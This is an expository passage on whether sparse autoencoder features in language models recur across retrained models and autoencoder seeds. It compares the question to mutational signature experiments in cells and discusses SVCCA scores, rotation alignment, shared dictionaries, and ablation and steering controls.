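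Cells also mutate without treatment. Control colonies, given only solvents or other harmless ingredients, gained about 245 substitutions each. Kucab and colleagues accepted a signature only if the treated cells had significantly more mutations than the controls and a clearly different pattern. They then subtracted the control pattern. This method requires no factorisation, because the researchers know which treatment each cell received.

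They obtained signatures for 41 of the 79 agents. The signature of simulated sunlight had a cosine of 0.94 with the one that NMF had found in cancers linked to ultraviolet light. For aristolochic acid, a plant toxin that causes cancers of the urinary tract, the cosine was 0.99. Sequencing errors are not a plausible explanation for these matches, because the control cells went through the same sequencing. A quirk of NMF is not plausible either, because the experiment did not use NMF.

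A match shows that an agent can produce a signature, but not that it did so in a particular patient. For example, dibenzo[a,l]pyrene left a pattern similar to that of aristolochic acid, an unrelated chemical. The absence of a signature is also hard to interpret, because three agents produced one only when Kucab and colleagues added liver enzymes, which convert some chemicals into their harmful form.

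### Retraining the language model

Researchers can test whether a feature depends on one model's training by training another model from a different seed and matching features by their activations on the same text. They usually cannot compare the features' directions by cosine, because the same information can be represented in different coordinates in each model.

A comparison published in 2023 matched autoencoder features between two one-layer transformers trained from different random seeds. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons, so the features matched more closely across the two models than the neurons did. But because each model had its own separately trained autoencoder, the comparison does not show how much of the remaining disagreement came from the models and how much from the autoencoders.

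In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested a weaker form of agreement, namely whether matching features in models of different sizes or versions have similar positions relative to one another. They paired features by their activations, then used singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which finds the coordinates in which the paired directions correlate best and averages these correlations. Rotating either dictionary does not change the score.

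Lan and colleagues found a score of 0.70 at one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. Features for related concepts were also arranged similarly across models. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairs. This random score is higher because a small group is easier to line up by chance. However, for 21 features about countries in two Gemma models, the score of 0.39 was not significantly higher than the 0.17 for random pairs.

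These scores describe only a minority of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed features for punctuation and similar tokens, pairs whose strongest tokens shared no word, and cases where several features had the same match, which usually left about 20% of the pairs. Comparison with random pairings shows that the agreement is not due to chance, but it does not correct for selecting the features that match best.

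As a further control, Lan and colleagues compared autoencoders for a trained Pythia-70m with autoencoders for a version with random weights and found little similarity, which shows that trained and untrained models have different features. Comparing two untrained models would better test whether agreement between models requires learning. Their features might match well, since many would probably respond to single words.

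### One dictionary for several models

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, so researchers can now study retraining directly, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used nine seeds of Pythia-70m. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation would. McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. After this rotation, the autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance, almost as much as on its own model.

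The result suggests that the activations of retrained models have nearly the same shape. However, a high explained variance can come mostly from one dominant direction, and Delisle and Tan found such a direction in many language models. McCann also found that dictionaries trained on different models had an average nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.9 even without alignment. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, because unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would score far lower. But autoencoders that started from the same values and changed little during training could produce such a match, so the experiment needs repeating with independent starts.

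*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains one autoencoder for several language models instead of a separate dictionary for each. It first translates the models' activations into a shared space. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Given the same input, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, which was left out of the autoencoder's training. Two random sets of 32 features would share almost none, but some features are active on many inputs, so the overlap between models on different inputs would be a better baseline. The translation also aims to make the models alike, which accounts for some of the agreement.

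### Why the two kinds of agreement can differ

Features can be shared between language models and still be unstable across autoencoder seeds. Suppose the activations of two models are exact rotated copies of each other. Any dictionary that reconstructs the first model's activations will, after rotation, reconstruct the second's equally well. Its features therefore carry over to the second model even if they appear in only one autoencoder run, and an autoencoder trained from a new seed may still learn other directions.

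Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same Pythia-70m, and their average SVCCA score at matching layers was only 0.376, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. Some of this gap reflects training, because the Pythia autoencoders had seen only 100 million tokens. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two seeds scored 0.94. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that between 1.1% and 3.9% of features had a mutual match across autoencoder seeds on the same model, far fewer than in most studies. However, this rate changed in a consistent way across seeds as the researchers removed weights from the model.

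A feature can also be stable without being universal. Suppose one language model memorises a software licence because of the order of its training text. Every autoencoder trained on that model might find a feature for the licence, while a retrained model has none. The feature would still be real for someone who wants to understand that particular model, and failing a universality test would be the wrong reason to discard it.

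A crossed experiment could separate the two sources of disagreement. Researchers could train, say, five autoencoders on each of the ten models of one size in *PolyPythias*. If features matched as often between models as within one model, nearly all the disagreement would come from the autoencoders. If features matched much better within a model, retraining the model would have changed the features.

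Even a feature that passes both tests could be an artefact. The word "short" always begins with S, so autoencoders could make the same absorption error in every model trained on English.

### Removing and adding features

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by removing it or steering with it. Recurrence cannot replace this test, even across retrained models, because training on the same text could produce the same unused direction in all of them. The removal experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues compared averages over many features, so they do not show whether a model uses any particular feature.

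Features that recur can also have different effects. In the 2023 comparison, one pair of features had an activation correlation of 0.98 because both responded to the abbreviation of a journal's name in citations, but their direct effects on the scores of possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and their effects differed on tokens that were unlikely anyway. Within a single image model, Li found many matched pairs whose removal had different effects. McCann reports that steering vectors reversed their effect when carried over from one Pythia model to another.

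A change in the output does not prove that the feature is a natural unit. Suppose that a model uses two directions at right angles, f₁ and f₂, and an autoencoder has learned the mixture (f₁ + f₂)/√2. If only f₁ is active, removing the mixture from the activation leaves

f₁ − ½(f₁ + f₂) = ½f₁ − ½f₂.

This halves the part the model uses and adds a negative amount of something unrelated, so the predictions will probably change. A convincing experiment therefore has to show that the effect is specific. Removing a feature for apostrophes should affect predictions of what follows apostrophes and little else, and it should have a larger effect than removing a random direction of the same size. The random direction is a control, like the untreated cells in Kucab and colleagues' experiment.

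A missing effect is also ambiguous, because the model may have a second route to the same answer. Steering can instead produce a misleading effect, because a strong push can move the activations outside their normal range, where the model's response shows little about how it usually works.

Intervening on many parts of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, but these estimates can also be misleading. McCann compared them with the measured effects of replacing each of the six layers in Pythia-70m with its average output and found a correlation of only 0.05. A method that adds up gradients along the path from the average output to the actual one had a correlation of 0.98.

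None of these interventions changes what caused the feature. The closest equivalent to exposing cells to a chemical would be to change the training text. Researchers could train small language models with and without court documents, using several seeds for each. If a feature for court citations appeared only in the models trained with those documents, that would show where the feature comes from.
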